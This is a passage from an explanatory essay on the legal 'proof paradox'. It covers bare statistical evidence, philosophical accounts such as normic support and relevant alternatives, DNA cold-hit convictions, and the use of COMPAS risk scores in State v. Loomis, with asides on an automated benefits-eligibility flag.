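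The organizers have the same evidence against every other spectator as they have against A, so the thin margin may not fully explain the injustice. If they sued all 1,000, they would win 499 suits against people who had paid. Counting the gate money, they would have collected 1,499 admissions for 1,000 seats.

In the prison yard, a hundred trials on the same evidence would end in a hundred convictions, and everyone in the courtroom would know beforehand that one of them was wrong. Ordinary trials do not guarantee a false conviction. Suppose that a hundred unrelated defendants each face evidence that makes guilt 99 percent likely, and that the errors are independent. The chance that all of them are guilty is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, but on average one is innocent, just as in the yard. If the standard of proof is set by weighing the harm of false convictions against the harm of false acquittals,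 convicting all hundred prisoners is better than acquitting them all as long as a false conviction is less than 99 times as bad as a false acquittal.

The English lawyer Thomas Starkie objected to this way of reasoning in 1824. He wrote that to convict on any finite degree of probability is to accept that "an innocent man should be sacrificed for the sake of punishing the rest". The philosopher Martin Smith uses the passage as the epigraph to *Against Legal Probabilism*. Starkie's objection may go too far, because it would also rule out relying on witnesses, and courts know that they convict some innocent people that way too.

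*Legal proof and statistical conjunctions* (Ross, 2020) describes the legal scholar Alexander Nunn's attempt to show that the guaranteed error matters even in a single trial. A state should not convict two people of a crime that a lone gunman committed. Nunn argues that if the same statistic would convict everyone in a group, and they cannot all be guilty, then convicting even one of them violates due process. He concedes that this does not explain Blue Bus, where a court that always blamed Blue could in principle be right every time. His argument also depends on knowing that the hundred men cannot all be guilty, which hardly seems to matter. If the footage were lost and prosecutors knew only that each man had a 99 percent chance of having joined in, all hundred might be guilty. Nunn's objection would then no longer apply, but the case against Ryan looks no stronger.

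Schauer thinks the example misdescribes what prosecutors do. They start with a particular act and ask who did it, whereas in the example we start with a man and ask whether he did something criminal. If Ryan is charged with stabbing the guard in the chest, and the guard has one chest wound, the chance that Ryan inflicted it is about 1 percent. Similarly, the chance that A made any particular one of the 501 fraudulent entries is 1 in 1,000.

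This would solve the puzzle only if joining a planned attack were not itself a crime. Many legal systems punish everyone who takes part in a joint attack, regardless of who struck which blow, and the prosecutor could specify the place, time and victim. Schauer also accepts that his point does not apply to Blue Bus, where we know exactly which accident the case is about.

### Mistakes that call for explanation

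If 99 percent is high enough, a high probability may be the wrong kind of support for a verdict. Smith develops this idea in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* from a remark about lotteries. If your ticket wins a hundred-ticket lottery, the result is unlikely but needs no special explanation, because some ticket had to win. But if you see what looks like a sheep in a meadow and there is no sheep, something must explain the mistake, such as a trick of the light.

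As Smith defines it, evidence gives a claim normic support if, given that evidence, it would be less normal for the claim to be false than true. "Less normal" here means needing more explanation, not happening less often. Lottery tickets nearly always lose, but the odds alone give no normic support to the claim that yours has lost. Smith proposes that courts should convict or impose liability only if the evidence as a whole gives the claim normic support. He would let courts keep a probability threshold as well, so his requirement can prevent a conviction but never make one easier.

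If Ryan is innocent, he is the man who stood apart in the footage. We already know there was such a man, and we need no special explanation for why it was Ryan. The footage therefore gives no normic support to his guilt. But if the second guard says he saw Ryan attack and Ryan did not, there must be some explanation, perhaps that the guard lied or mistook another prisoner for Ryan. The guard's testimony therefore does give normic support, and Smith thinks it would do so even if researchers had measured how often such witnesses are right.

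A court can apply this test by looking at the evidence in front of it. Smith counts this as an advantage over counterfactual sensitivity, which can depend on whether the defendant is in fact guilty. His test also allows a wrong conviction to be acceptable if a witness lied and the court had no reason to doubt the testimony.

In an article that predates his work on profiling, Di Bello argues that the test is too strict. Smith accepts that a DNA match found by searching a database may fail it, because an innocent person can match by chance. Di Bello replies that if so, virtually no other evidence used at trial can pass. The same problem might affect the guard's evidence, since an innocent prisoner can look like a guilty one by chance. Smith responds in *More on Normic Support and the Criminal Standard of Proof* with a fuller account of what his test implies for DNA, fingerprints and eyewitness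 identifications.

Even if the test sorts the cases correctly, it is hard to say why a court should care about it. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher point out that a mistake does just as much harm whether or not it needs an explanation. An innocent Ryan serves the same sentence either way. Smith concedes that his theory is less complete than theirs on this point. Gardiner, in *Legal Burdens of Proof and Statistical Evidence*, answers that a court wrongs an innocent defendant if all it can say afterwards is "you win some you lose some". This answer sounds right, but it nearly restates the intuition that Smith set out to explain.

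A more practical answer may be that when a mistake has an explanation, somebody can look for it. Ryan's lawyer might show that the guard had poor eyesight or a grudge. With the footage, the lawyer has nothing to discover, because nothing went wrong. The benefits claimant could be in either position. If the system relied on a payroll record that belongs to someone else, she can expose the mix-up, provided somebody tells her about the record. If it flagged her because 95 percent of people like her are ineligible, and she is one of the other 5 percent, she has no malfunction to find.

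### Ruling out the exception

Other philosophers explain the acquittal by saying that the court does not *know* that Ryan is guilty. A person can know something despite some risk of error. In one of Gardiner's examples, Millie asks people their middle names. Some people lie or leave out a name they dislike, so perhaps more than one in 10,000 answers is inaccurate, but when Jim truthfully tells her that his is David, she knows it. Someone who holds one of 10,000 lottery tickets and believes it has lost may be less likely to be wrong than Millie, but most epistemologists deny that she knows it has lost.

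One explanation is that to know something, you must rule out the relevant alternatives, the ways of being wrong that you cannot properly ignore. A birdwatcher who identifies a house sparrow must be able to tell it from a wren, but she need not rule out a lifelike robot. In the yard, the relevant alternative is that Ryan is the prisoner who refused. The footage would look the same if he were, so the court cannot use it to rule this out. The second guard's testimony can help, because he distinguishes Ryan from the prisoners who did not attack.

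The philosopher Sarah Moss, who also thinks that legal proof requires knowledge, gives a reason why the court may not ignore this possibility. Under her moral "rule of consideration", we should often keep in mind that the person we are judging may be an exception to the statistics. Smartt (2020) argues in *Reconsidering the rule of consideration* that Moss's account of proof depends crucially on this rule, and rejects the account.

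Without such a rule, it is difficult to say why one alternative is relevant and another is not. The second guard was far from the attack and would have given the same testimony if he had mistaken another prisoner for Ryan, so his testimony does not rule out that mistake. If a court may ignore a mistake that could easily have a probability of one in five, why must it take seriously a one-in-a-hundred chance that Ryan refused? Gardiner suggests that an alternative is relevant if the evidence points to it, and the footage does show a man refusing. But the guard's distance from the attack is also part of the evidence, and it points to the possibility that he mistook someone else for Ryan.

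Gardiner also doubts that knowledge should be the standard of proof. Nobody can know a falsehood, so if a conviction required knowledge, no conviction of an innocent person could have met the standard, however convincing the evidence. Civil courts seem to need less than knowledge, and criminal courts may need more, just as a surgeon should be surer about which kidney to remove than about where her neighbor went on vacation. And if "beyond reasonable doubt" meant knowledge, it would be strange that lawyers have argued about the phrase for so long without noticing. Gardiner therefore suggests asking instead whether the evidence rules out the relevant alternatives.

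### Blame without half measures

Gardiner also draws on a 2014 argument about blame by the philosopher Lara Buchak. Buchak observed that how much we blame someone depends on how serious the act was, not on how confident we are that the person did it. If you think there is a 50 percent chance that a friend gave away your secret, you wait until you have made up your mind before blaming her, rather than blaming her half as much.

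The footage makes us 99 percent confident that Ryan joined the attack, but it would be bizarre to blame each prisoner at 99 percent strength. If we believe the guard who says he saw Ryan, we blame Ryan fully. Blame therefore seems to require believing that the person did it, and high confidence may not amount to belief. A criminal conviction is partly a public way of blaming someone, so on this view a court needs evidence that supports belief.

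This gives a good reason to treat punishment differently from a bet. But one could accept that blame is all-or-nothing and still say that it becomes appropriate once our confidence passes some level, perhaps 95 percent. It would then be appropriate to blame Ryan. A defender of Buchak can answer that we often blame people on the word of witnesses who are less reliable than that, yet hesitate in the prison yard case even at 99 percent. But this answer relies on the reactions we wanted to explain. To explain why a witness can justify belief when a stronger statistic cannot, we have to go back to an account such as Smith's or Gardiner's.

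### A prisoner who could have refused

David Wasserman, writing about the gatecrasher in 1992, thought the wrong lay in how the court treats the defendant. In a passage Ross quotes, he complained that judging a spectator by the crowd ignores his "capacity to diverge from his associates or from his past". On this view, convicting Ryan because of what the other prisoners did treats him as if he had to join them, although the footage proves that a prisoner could refuse. The second guard's testimony, by contrast, is about what Ryan himself chose to do.

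Wasserman's complaint captures much of what is offensive about using the Hmong brothers' ancestry against them in Minneapolis, but it is less convincing about the yard. The figure of 99 in 100 describes what ninety-nine men have already chosen to do, though each could have chosen differently. It doesn't predict what men like Ryan will do, and the court infers only that Ryan was probably one of the ninety-nine. The complaint also seems too broad. Courts often hear that a defendant had threatened the victim before, and this too is a reason to think that he did not diverge from his past.

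In 2008, the legal scholar Amit Pundik pointed out that Wasserman's argument does not fit Blue Bus well. The defendant is a company, not a driver, and the company chose how many buses to run. It is hard to see how a verdict based on that number fails to treat the company as capable of making choices.

### Adding one statistic to another

Ross raises a problem for all of these accounts by adding evidence to Blue Bus. In his version, Blue runs 75 percent of the buses on the route and Red runs 25 percent. The bus that caused the accident left fresh tire marks that only one brand of tire could have made. Ninety percent of Blue's buses have that brand, but only 5 percent of Red's do. The police also find a hubcap on the road, of a type used on 96 percent of Blue's buses and 2 percent of Red's. Ross regards each of these items as merely statistical, but he finds it hard to accept that a court with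 all three should deny the victim any compensation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the rule for combining such figures. We start with the odds before the new evidence and multiply them by a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence would be if one claim were true with how probable it would be if its rival were true. Doing this for the tire and then for the hubcap gives

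(0.75 / 0.25) × (0.90 / 0.05) × (0.96 / 0.02) = 3 × 18 × 48 = 2,592.

The odds that the bus was Blue's are therefore 2,592 to 1, a probability of about 99.96 percent. Ross puts the chance of error at around 1 in 4,000 by multiplying 0.25 by 0.05 by 0.02. Strictly, that product is the share of all buses on the route that are Red's and have both parts. Since we know the bus in the accident had both parts, the chance that it was Red's is somewhat higher, about 1 in 2,600.

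The multiplication assumes that the two parts are independent within each company, meaning that a bus with the tire is no more likely than the company's other buses to have the hubcap. Ross stipulates that there is no known correlation, but real companies buy and repair buses in batches. If every Red bus with the hubcap also had the tire, 2 percent of Red's buses would have both parts, instead of 0.1 percent. If the parts were still independent in Blue's fleet, the odds would drop to about 130 to 1. That would still be strong evidence against Blue, but the chance of error would be about twenty times as high.

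Juries have convicted people after experts multiplied probabilities without establishing that the events were independent. After a robbery in Los Angeles in 1964, prosecutors had a mathematician multiply the frequencies of features such as a beard, a mustache, blond hair and a ponytail to get 1 in 12 million. But men with beards may well be more likely than other men to have mustaches, and nobody had obtained the individual frequencies by a reliable method. The jury convicted Janet and Malcolm Collins, and California's Supreme Court later reversed the conviction. In Britain, at the trial of Sally Clark, whose two baby sons had died, a pediatrician squared the 1 in 8,543 chance of a sudden infant death in a family like hers to get about 1 in 73 million. He ignored genetic or environmental causes that might have affected both children. An appeal court later overturned her conviction.

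But when the figures are sound, Ross thinks that none of the accounts explains why combining them should help. A lottery player does not know that she will lose when there is one draw, and splitting the same odds across several smaller draws should not change that. A Red bus might have both parts by chance, so the evidence does not seem to provide normic support. Wasserman's objection to judging by groups also applies, if it applies to companies at all, because the figures for tires and hubcaps describe whole fleets. Ross also gives a criminal version, in which a prisoner recaptured after the attack matches DNA on a knife from the yard.

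One could reply that the tire marks and the hubcap are not bare statistics, because they are traces of the accident, like the tire tracks in Wells's experiment. Ross says that the evidence would have been unchanged if a Red bus had been responsible, but only about one Red bus in a thousand would have left both traces. The market share would have been unchanged, but it contributes only the factor of 3, and without it the odds would still be 864 to 1.

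A purer test would combine only statistics that don't depend on traces of the event. Suppose we know, in addition to the footage, that nearly all members of Ryan's gang join such attacks, as do nearly all men with sentences as long as his. If these facts are independent in the required way, the probability of his guilt may rise above 99.9 percent, yet convicting him seems hardly more acceptable than before. If that reaction is right, the combined bus case persuades us because of where the added evidence comes from, not how much of it there is.

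Ross considers another reply, that the combined case is weaker than it seems. According to the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, jurors try to fit evidence into a story. A blue bus skidding and losing a hubcap is easier to picture than the coincidences that would clear the company. The philosopher John Hawthorne noticed a similar effect with lotteries. People readily say they know they will not win the New York lottery thirty years in a row, but they would not claim to know they will lose one enormous lottery with the same odds. If the combined bus case misleads us in this way, the accounts can consistently reject statistics, however many there are.

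Ross points out a drawback of this defense. Eyewitnesses also provide vivid stories, so the same psychology may explain why we prefer the guard to the footage. He adds that courts might have reason to respect these reactions even if they are biased, because the public must see trials as fair, but he does not find this fully satisfying.

An AI system that flags a benefits claimant may also have combined many pieces of data. Some may be like the hubcap, such as a wage payment an employer reported under her name. Others may be like Ryan's gang, such as her age and neighborhood. An officer who sees only the recommendation cannot tell which kind it rests on.

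### With and without blame

Buchak's argument applies only to decisions to blame someone. Wasserman's is a little broader and applies whenever an official infers what a person chose to do, whether or not the choice was wrong. It would not apply to deciding whether a claimant has reached retirement age.

Smith's account covers much more. He imagines a hundred people carrying televisions out of a looted store when the register shows that only one was paid for. The police stop one of them, Joe. Smith thinks it would be unjust to convict Joe on this evidence, to tell his employer that he is a thief, or even to believe it privately. He is inclined to require normic support for every justified belief, including beliefs about lottery tickets, which wrong nobody. The relevant-alternatives account also began as a general theory of knowledge, which is why it applies to sparrows. Moss's rule of consideration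 is narrower because it concerns beliefs about people, but it can apply even when nobody is to blame.

*The Foundations of Criminal Law Epistemology* (2022) describes recent attempts to set standards for verdicts using the precise tools of epistemology. In *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, Krauss objects that the defects philosophers find in statistics do not prevent a court from getting the facts right. The objection has more force outside the courtroom, because people often act sensibly on probabilities without believing anything definite. For example, you may not know that your lottery ticket has lost, but you would be foolish to spend the prize. In 1902, a Maine court similarly allowed that people may rely on "mere probability" in their own affairs but denied that a court may find a fact on that basis.

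The broader accounts therefore count most clearly against public decisions that state something about a person as a fact. Gardiner would probably go further. In one of her examples, the police search underage students arriving at a house party because underage drinking is ubiquitous at such parties. A search requires only "reasonable suspicion", which lawyers put at between 10 and 50 percent, but Gardiner still thinks there is something dubious about this search.

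Suppose the recommendation is bare statistical evidence. Which accounts count against the benefits officer's letter then depends on what she writes to the claimant. If she accuses the claimant of hiding income, she is blaming the claimant, and all four kinds of account count against the letter. If she writes only that the claimant no longer qualifies, Buchak's argument does not apply, but on Smith's and Gardiner's accounts she still asserts something her evidence does not entitle her to believe. She could instead write that the system has flagged the case and ask for a recent payslip. She would then be asserting no more than a probability, and the claimant would have a chance to show that her case is the exception.

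## DNA matches: when courts accept a number

Most philosophers would acquit Ryan even though his guilt is 99 percent probable. Yet courts have convicted people on a DNA match alone, and experts also express the strength of a match as a probability. If those convictions are justified, either bare statistics can sometimes support a verdict or a DNA match is more than a bare statistic.

Cold hits are the purest examples. Police find DNA at a crime scene but have no suspect, so they search a database of stored profiles and match it to someone against whom there is little or no other evidence. *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions* discusses the case of Martell Chubbs, whom police in California arrested in 2012 for the rape and murder of a young woman in 1977. His profile in a national database matched DNA from the scene. Nothing else connected him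 to the crime, but a court convicted him of second-degree murder.

### From a match to a probability

Experts often report a random match probability, which is the chance that an unrelated person picked at random from a given population would have the matching profile. It is not the probability that the suspect left the DNA, which also depends on how many other people could have left it.

Suppose a million people could have left the DNA, and before the test each is equally likely to have done so. If the random match probability is p, we should expect about 1,000,000 × p of them to match by coincidence. The probability that a suspect who matches is the source is then about

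1 / (1 + 1,000,000 × p).

| Random match probability | Expected coincidental matches | Probability that the suspect is the source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 91% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 | 99.9% |

In Chubbs's case, the first laboratory put the random match probability at 1 in 10,000 for a Black person. A program called TrueAllele later calculated that the match was 1.62 quintillion times more probable if Chubbs was the source than if an unrelated Black person was. Schmidt and colleagues treat the about 800,000 Black men and boys in California in 1977 as the possible sources. With TrueAllele's figure, the probability that Chubbs was the source is above 99.9999999999 percent. With the first laboratory's figure, we should expect about 80 coincidental matches, so the probability is about 1 percent. Companies usually keep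 secret how such programs work, so a defendant may be unable to find out why two analyses of the same DNA differ so much.

Searching a database increases the chance of finding a coincidental match. If police compare a profile shared by one person in a million with 300,000 stored profiles, and the true source is not in the database, there is about a one-in-four chance that somebody will match. But a search that finds exactly one match also rules out the other 299,999 people. If there were a million possible sources, including everyone in the database, only 700,000 remain untested. The probability that the suspect is the source is then 59 percent, up from 50 percent if only the suspect had been tested.

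### What the number leaves out

Lawyers and experts sometimes treat the random match probability as the chance that the suspect is not the source, a mistake known as the prosecutor's fallacy. 600 Camp's *Lies, damn lies, and statistics* (2023), a post on a law blog, describes a robbery trial in which an expert testified that one person in 4,100 would match DNA from a bandana as strongly as the defendant, Johnson, did. The prosecutor told the jury there was a "1 in 4,100 chance that it's not him". Among a million possible sources, about 244 other people would match that well, so without other evidence the chance that the DNA was Johnson's would be about 0.4 percent. A federal appeals court identified the error but did not treat it as a reason to reverse his conviction.

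Even a correctly calculated random match probability leaves out several sources of error. It applies to unrelated people, but brothers share much of their DNA. When Troy Brown stood trial for raping a nine-year-old girl, an expert gave the chance of a match as 1 in 3 million for the general public and 1 in 6,500 for a brother. According to Quimbee's case summary, *McDaniel v. Brown*, a later report suggested that the chance of at least one of his brothers matching might be as high as 1 in 66. This mattered because two of them lived near the girl. The ABA Journal's *Misstated DNA Probabilities Not Ground for Reversal, High Court Says* reports that the U.S. Supreme Court still ruled against Brown in 2010 because it found the remaining evidence of his guilt convincing.

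Laboratories also make mistakes. If a laboratory wrongly reports a match in one of every 10,000 comparisons with people who are not the source, an innocent person's risk of a false match is about 1 in 10,000, however rare the profile is. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for American judges, discusses whether a random match probability smaller than the false positive rate is irrelevant or prejudicial. Schmidt and colleagues calculate that if courts convicted 100 people a day on evidence as strong as TrueAllele's figure against Chubbs, they would convict one innocent person about every 30 million years. That calculation assumes the figure is right, and a single mislabeled sample could produce a wrong conviction much sooner. Testing a fresh sample from the suspect would catch some of these errors, but not contamination of the crime scene evidence.

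Finally, the source of the DNA may be innocent. In *Hodgkins v. State*, the only evidence linking a man to a Florida murder was his DNA in scrapings from the victim's fingernails. A jury convicted him and the court sentenced him to death. According to Justia's *Hodgkins v. State*, the state's supreme court threw out the conviction because someone else could have killed her after her contact with him and left no detectable DNA.

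### Measured and invented frequencies

Analysts calculate a random match probability by multiplying the frequencies of several genetic features. The mathematician in *People v. Collins*, the Los Angeles robbery trial, used the same method to get 1 in 12 million, but had no reliable frequencies, and the features were not independent. For DNA, geneticists have published how common each feature is in various populations and can check whether the features occur independently.

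Even if 1 in 12 million had been right, it would have been the probability that a random couple matched the description, not the probability that Janet and Malcolm Collins were innocent. If 6 million couples could have committed the robbery, we should expect an average of 0.5 coincidental matches among the others. Without other evidence, the probability that the Collinses were the robbers would then be about 67 percent. California's Supreme Court was therefore right to be suspicious of the figure, regardless of where it came from.

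### When DNA is the only evidence

England's leading case began on the evening of June 11, 2016, when Janice Carr got into her car near Wimbledon Park station in London. A man opened the driver's door, put a hand over her mouth and twisted her head. She lost a gold necklace in the struggle, and when she screamed he ran off with a second man. Swabs from the outside door handle contained DNA from at least two people. The main contributor's profile matched Jonathan Tsekiri's, with a random match probability of 1 in a billion. Carr did not pick him out at an identification procedure. Tsekiri did not answer questions in his police interview or testify at trial, and the jury convicted him.

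In *R v Tsekiri* (2017), the Court of Appeal agreed with Tsekiri's lawyers that DNA was the only evidence connecting him to the robbery when the prosecution finished its case. Carr's description of a stocky white man in a woolen hat could have fit thousands of men in South London. The court still dismissed Tsekiri's appeal, holding that a match of about 1 in a billion can be enough to put a case before a jury, depending on the facts. It saw "no sensible rationale" for a rule, suggested in an earlier judgment, that DNA on a movable object left at the scene could never be enough by itself.

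Most of the factors it listed concern how the DNA got there. Judges should ask whether the defendant has a plausible innocent explanation, whether the offender must have touched the object, and how easily someone could have moved it. They should also consider whether the defendant is connected to the area, whether he was the main contributor to a mixed sample, and whether his DNA could have arrived through another person or object. Tsekiri's case was fairly strong on these points. The robber had certainly used the door handle, and an expert thought indirect transfer unlikely.

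The size of the number matters too. In *Regina v Lashley*, decided in 2000, the only evidence was DNA on a cigarette left at the scene, and seven to ten men in the United Kingdom would have had the same profile. If they were all equally likely to have smoked it, the chance that it was Lashley's was 10 to 14 percent. The court held that the judge should have stopped the trial, but added that the extra evidence needed in such a case might be "very limited".

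American courts have also upheld convictions on DNA alone. Some defendants have argued that a cold hit only places them in a class of possible suspects. Krauss's *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence* cites a 2010 legal review by Andrea Roth, who found that appeals courts had "uniformly rejected" this argument. In *Roberson v. State* (2000), a Texas court upheld a rape conviction although the victim could not identify her attacker.

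Courts are more cautious when the DNA has an innocent explanation. Temple Law's *DNA as Proof of Guilt* contrasts the Texas case with *State v. Dawson*, a 2021 Connecticut Supreme Court case. Police found a gun in bushes near where Andre Dawson and several other men had been sitting. DNA on the gun was consistent with Dawson's, and would be equally consistent with that of about one in 1.5 million African Americans. But the analyst could not tell whether he had touched the gun, touched something that later touched it, or sneezed nearby. She also did not know when the DNA got there, and two other people who had been present gave no samples. The court ruled the evidence insufficient.

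The Court of Appeals of Virginia took a similar approach in *John Walter Brown, II v. Commonwealth of Virginia* (2025). Burglars had broken into an equipment dealer's shop and left a soda can and cigarette butts with the DNA of Brown, a former employee, on them. The court treated the DNA like a fingerprint. It could show that Brown had been there at some time, but the prosecution also needed circumstances that reasonably excluded an earlier visit. The manager had cleaned and locked the shop before the weekend of the burglary, more than a week after Brown was last allowed on the property. The court upheld his conviction, also citing a truck on the security footage and his possible grudge over being fired.

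In December 2025, a New York appeals court upheld a burglary conviction in which mixed DNA was the only direct physical link to the defendant. Casemine's *People v. Cipriani*, a commentary on the ruling, notes that the prosecution also used testimony from a community supervision officer. A month earlier, a California appeals court revived a murder charge because new techniques had linked a man's DNA to a decades-old killing in San Diego (Daley, 2025, *New DNA Analysis Enough For Murder Case, Calif. Panel Says*). That ruling lets the prosecution proceed, which requires less evidence than a conviction.

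Roth (2010), in *Safety in Numbers?*, suggests that courts should demand a source probability of at least 99.9 percent in cold-hit cases. She argues that a sufficiently high probability can produce the "actual belief" in guilt that the criminal standard requires. A match of 1 in a billion meets this threshold only if there are no more than about a million possible sources. If 5 million men could have touched Carr's door handle, the probability that the DNA was Tsekiri's would be about 99.5 percent. Roth's test would therefore require courts to decide who belongs in the pool of possible sources, which brings back the problem of choosing a reference class.

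### Is a match bare statistical evidence?

Ross (2019), in *Rehabilitating Statistical Evidence*, treats cold hits as a reason to accept verdicts based on statistics alone. In his example, a stranger sexually assaults someone in a secluded park, and the victim cannot describe the attacker. The only evidence is a DNA match with a profile on file, and a scientist puts the chance that the DNA belongs to someone else at 1 in 10 million. Ross argues that philosophers who would reject such a case wrongly hold courts to standards meant for individual inquirers. An individual can believe that someone is *probably* guilty and act with appropriate caution, but a court has to convict or acquit. If it refuses to rely on the match, it must treat the suspect as if there were no case against him.

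This is a good reason not to copy the rules for private belief into criminal law. It helps the benefits officer less, because she can usually ask for more documents before she decides.

Ross, in *Recent work on the proof paradox*, also points out that two objections to convicting Ryan do not apply to cold hits. The incentive argument fails because whether people expect DNA to implicate them depends on whether they commit a crime. The other objection is to evidence that would guarantee a mistake if courts used it against everyone in a group, and a cold hit is not evidence of that kind.

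Other philosophers accept many of these convictions but deny that the evidence is bare. A match comes from testing the suspect's own DNA, and the result would probably have been different if he had not been the source. The match therefore has the counterfactual sensitivity that Blue's share of the buses lacks. Krauss also reports Enoch and Fisher's view that a court infers that the suspect left the DNA because this best explains the match, rather than inferring guilt from his membership in a mostly guilty group.

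Schmidt and colleagues use the same idea against Smith's view that a DNA match alone may not provide normic support. If Chubbs left the DNA, one fact about his body explains both the profile at the scene and the profile in the database. If he did not, explaining the match requires a second person who happened to have the same profile, and two separate causal histories. Schmidt and colleagues argue that the simpler explanation is also the more normal one, so the match does provide normic support.

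A DNA match must still make it very likely that the suspect left the DNA, even if, as they argue, this explanation differs from coincidence in its cause as well as its probability. Suppose the first laboratory's figure of 1 in 10,000 had been correct. Chubbs would still have been very unlikely to match if he was not the source, and his having left the DNA would still have been the simpler explanation. Yet with 800,000 possible sources and no other evidence, the chance that he left it would have been only about 1 percent. Unlike the prison yard footage, a DNA match depends on something about the suspect himself, but that difference cannot make up for so low a probability.

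Roth's appeal to very high probabilities also doesn't fully explain the contrast between DNA matches and the prison yard case. Krauss observes that the prison yard case was supposed to show that no probability is high enough if the evidence is merely statistical. If 999 out of 1,000 prisoners had attacked the guard, each man's guilt would be 99.9 percent probable, which is Roth's threshold. Many philosophers would presumably still refuse to convict. Ordinary people might be willing to, since mock jurors' reluctance largely disappeared at 99.9 percent in the 1996 experiment by Wright and colleagues.

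The benefits officer's system could resemble a DNA test if it checks facts about each claimant. But if an agency uses it to search for suspects, a low base rate can make many of its flags wrong, as in Chiao's medical test. Suppose the system checks a million claimants, of whom 1,000 are ineligible. If it flags all 1,000 and also one in every 1,000 eligible claimants, about half its flags will be wrong. A flag would be much stronger evidence against a claimant whose employer had already reported undeclared wages.

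### Where else courts accept statistics

Chiao argues that courts have no general rule against statistical evidence. They use it when the question is about a probability or a group, as when a patient claims a doctor reduced her chance of survival, or a company claims a competitor's trademark confuses consumers. They also accept it for some claims about what happened to particular people, especially when individual proof would be impossible or very expensive. Paternity suits, for example, often depend on DNA.

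In mass tort cases, many people sue over similar injuries. Krauss describes how people exposed to a toxic substance use studies showing that a disease is more common among those exposed, because they usually cannot prove what caused any one person's illness. In the litigation over Agent Orange, the herbicide American forces used in Vietnam, a court warned that requiring individual evidence might let companies escape liability when they had almost certainly injured thousands of people. In employment discrimination cases, courts compare minority workers' share of an employer's hires with their share of the qualified population.

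In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), workers at a meat-processing plant sued over unpaid time spent putting on and taking off protective gear, and the U.S. Supreme Court accepted average dressing times to help establish how much they had worked. But in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the court had refused to let about 1.5 million female employees sue together for sex discrimination, although they had shown that women were underrepresented in management across the company. The majority objected, among other things, that local managers made the employment decisions and that the figures did not show that any particular woman had suffered discrimination.

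We can partly reconcile these cases by asking how much the average tells us about each person. Workers who put on similar gear probably take similar amounts of time, but a company-wide shortage of female managers is compatible with fair treatment in some stores and serious discrimination in others. Even so, four of the nine justices in *Dukes* disagreed with the majority, and Chiao thinks both positions are reasonable.

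He uses *McCleskey v. Kemp*, the Georgia case about race and death sentences, to show that refusing to act on statistics can also be controversial. Justice Lewis Powell wrote for the majority that capital sentencing requires "uniquely human judgments" about each defendant. The prosecutor, judge and jury might have thought McCleskey's crime bad enough to justify death whatever the victim's race.

Here the demand for individualized evidence helped the state defend its plan to execute a man, although the usual argument for requiring such evidence is that it protects people from the state. He could hardly have met the demand, since officials and jurors who are influenced by race rarely admit it and may not know it.

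## Risk scores before judges: State v. Loomis and the Dane County trial

Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, challenged the state with the same demand for individualized evidence that had defeated McCleskey. His sentencing papers included a computer program's rating of his risk of committing another crime, based on how people with similar histories had behaved.

Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The court dismissed the other charges but could still take them into account at sentencing.

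### What the Wisconsin court allowed

The program, COMPAS, uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate several risks on a scale from one to ten. Loomis's report listed 21 questions and answers about his past, which showed 12 earlier arrests and four new charges or arrests while on probation. He scored high for pretrial misconduct, for reoffending in general and for violent reoffending. The report also carried a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison.

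The prosecutor cited the scores anyway. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". The judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation, along with the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and his past behavior under supervision. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of extended supervision.

Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process for three reasons. The developer, Northpointe, kept its formula secret, so he could not check the scores' accuracy. COMPAS took his gender into account. And the judge had used data about a group, although Wisconsin law entitled Loomis to an individualized sentence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

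Justice Ann Walsh Bradley reasoned that Loomis could check the listed answers and argue that other facts made the scores wrong. She thought that considering gender made the predictions more accurate. She conceded that a sentence that depended decisively on COMPAS would raise a due process problem about individualization, because the program was designed to assess groups. But she thought a judge who weighs the scores with other evidence has more information and can therefore fit the sentence better to the person.

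Her answer relies on the judge's discretion. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its own staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10 percent of cases, and the court expected judges to be similarly willing to disregard a score. The court let judges consider scores when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, setting conditions of supervision, or assessing whether someone could live safely in the community. They could not use scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score could not be the determining factor in deciding whether someone could be supervised in the community. Judges also had to name other factors that independently supported the sentence.

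Any presentence report with COMPAS scores now had to warn the judge that:

- the developer had refused to reveal how the program weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies had raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk;
- the program compares defendants with a national sample, nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change;
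- the corrections department was meant to use it for treatment, supervision and parole, not sentencing.

These rules are hard to reconcile with Loomis's own sentencing. The judge cited the scores when ruling out probation, which is close to using them to decide whether to imprison him. The court answered that the judge had given the scores little or no weight, and the judge had said the sentence would have been the same without them. Loomis's lawyer conceded that the defense would not have challenged the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS. The case therefore leaves open whether a score could justify a sentence that the other evidence did not already support.

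The requirement of independent support is also weaker than it sounds, because the scores depend largely on criminal history, according to Northpointe's own guide. The judge cited Loomis's record and his failures under supervision as separate reasons, but they were probably among the main reasons his scores were high. A judge who cannot see the formula cannot tell how much of the score is new information and may count the same arrests twice. *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023), a book chapter that takes Loomis as its main example, argues more generally that nobody can give a prediction the right weight without knowing the reasons for it. It concludes that human supervision cannot make up for an unsuitable tool, and that officials should have to show that a tool is based on the right factors before anyone uses it.

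### Is a score from his own record bare?

The prison yard footage shows nothing about Ryan except that he was there, but COMPAS starts with facts about Loomis, and many of these are things he did. If he had been arrested twice instead of twelve times, his scores would probably have been lower.

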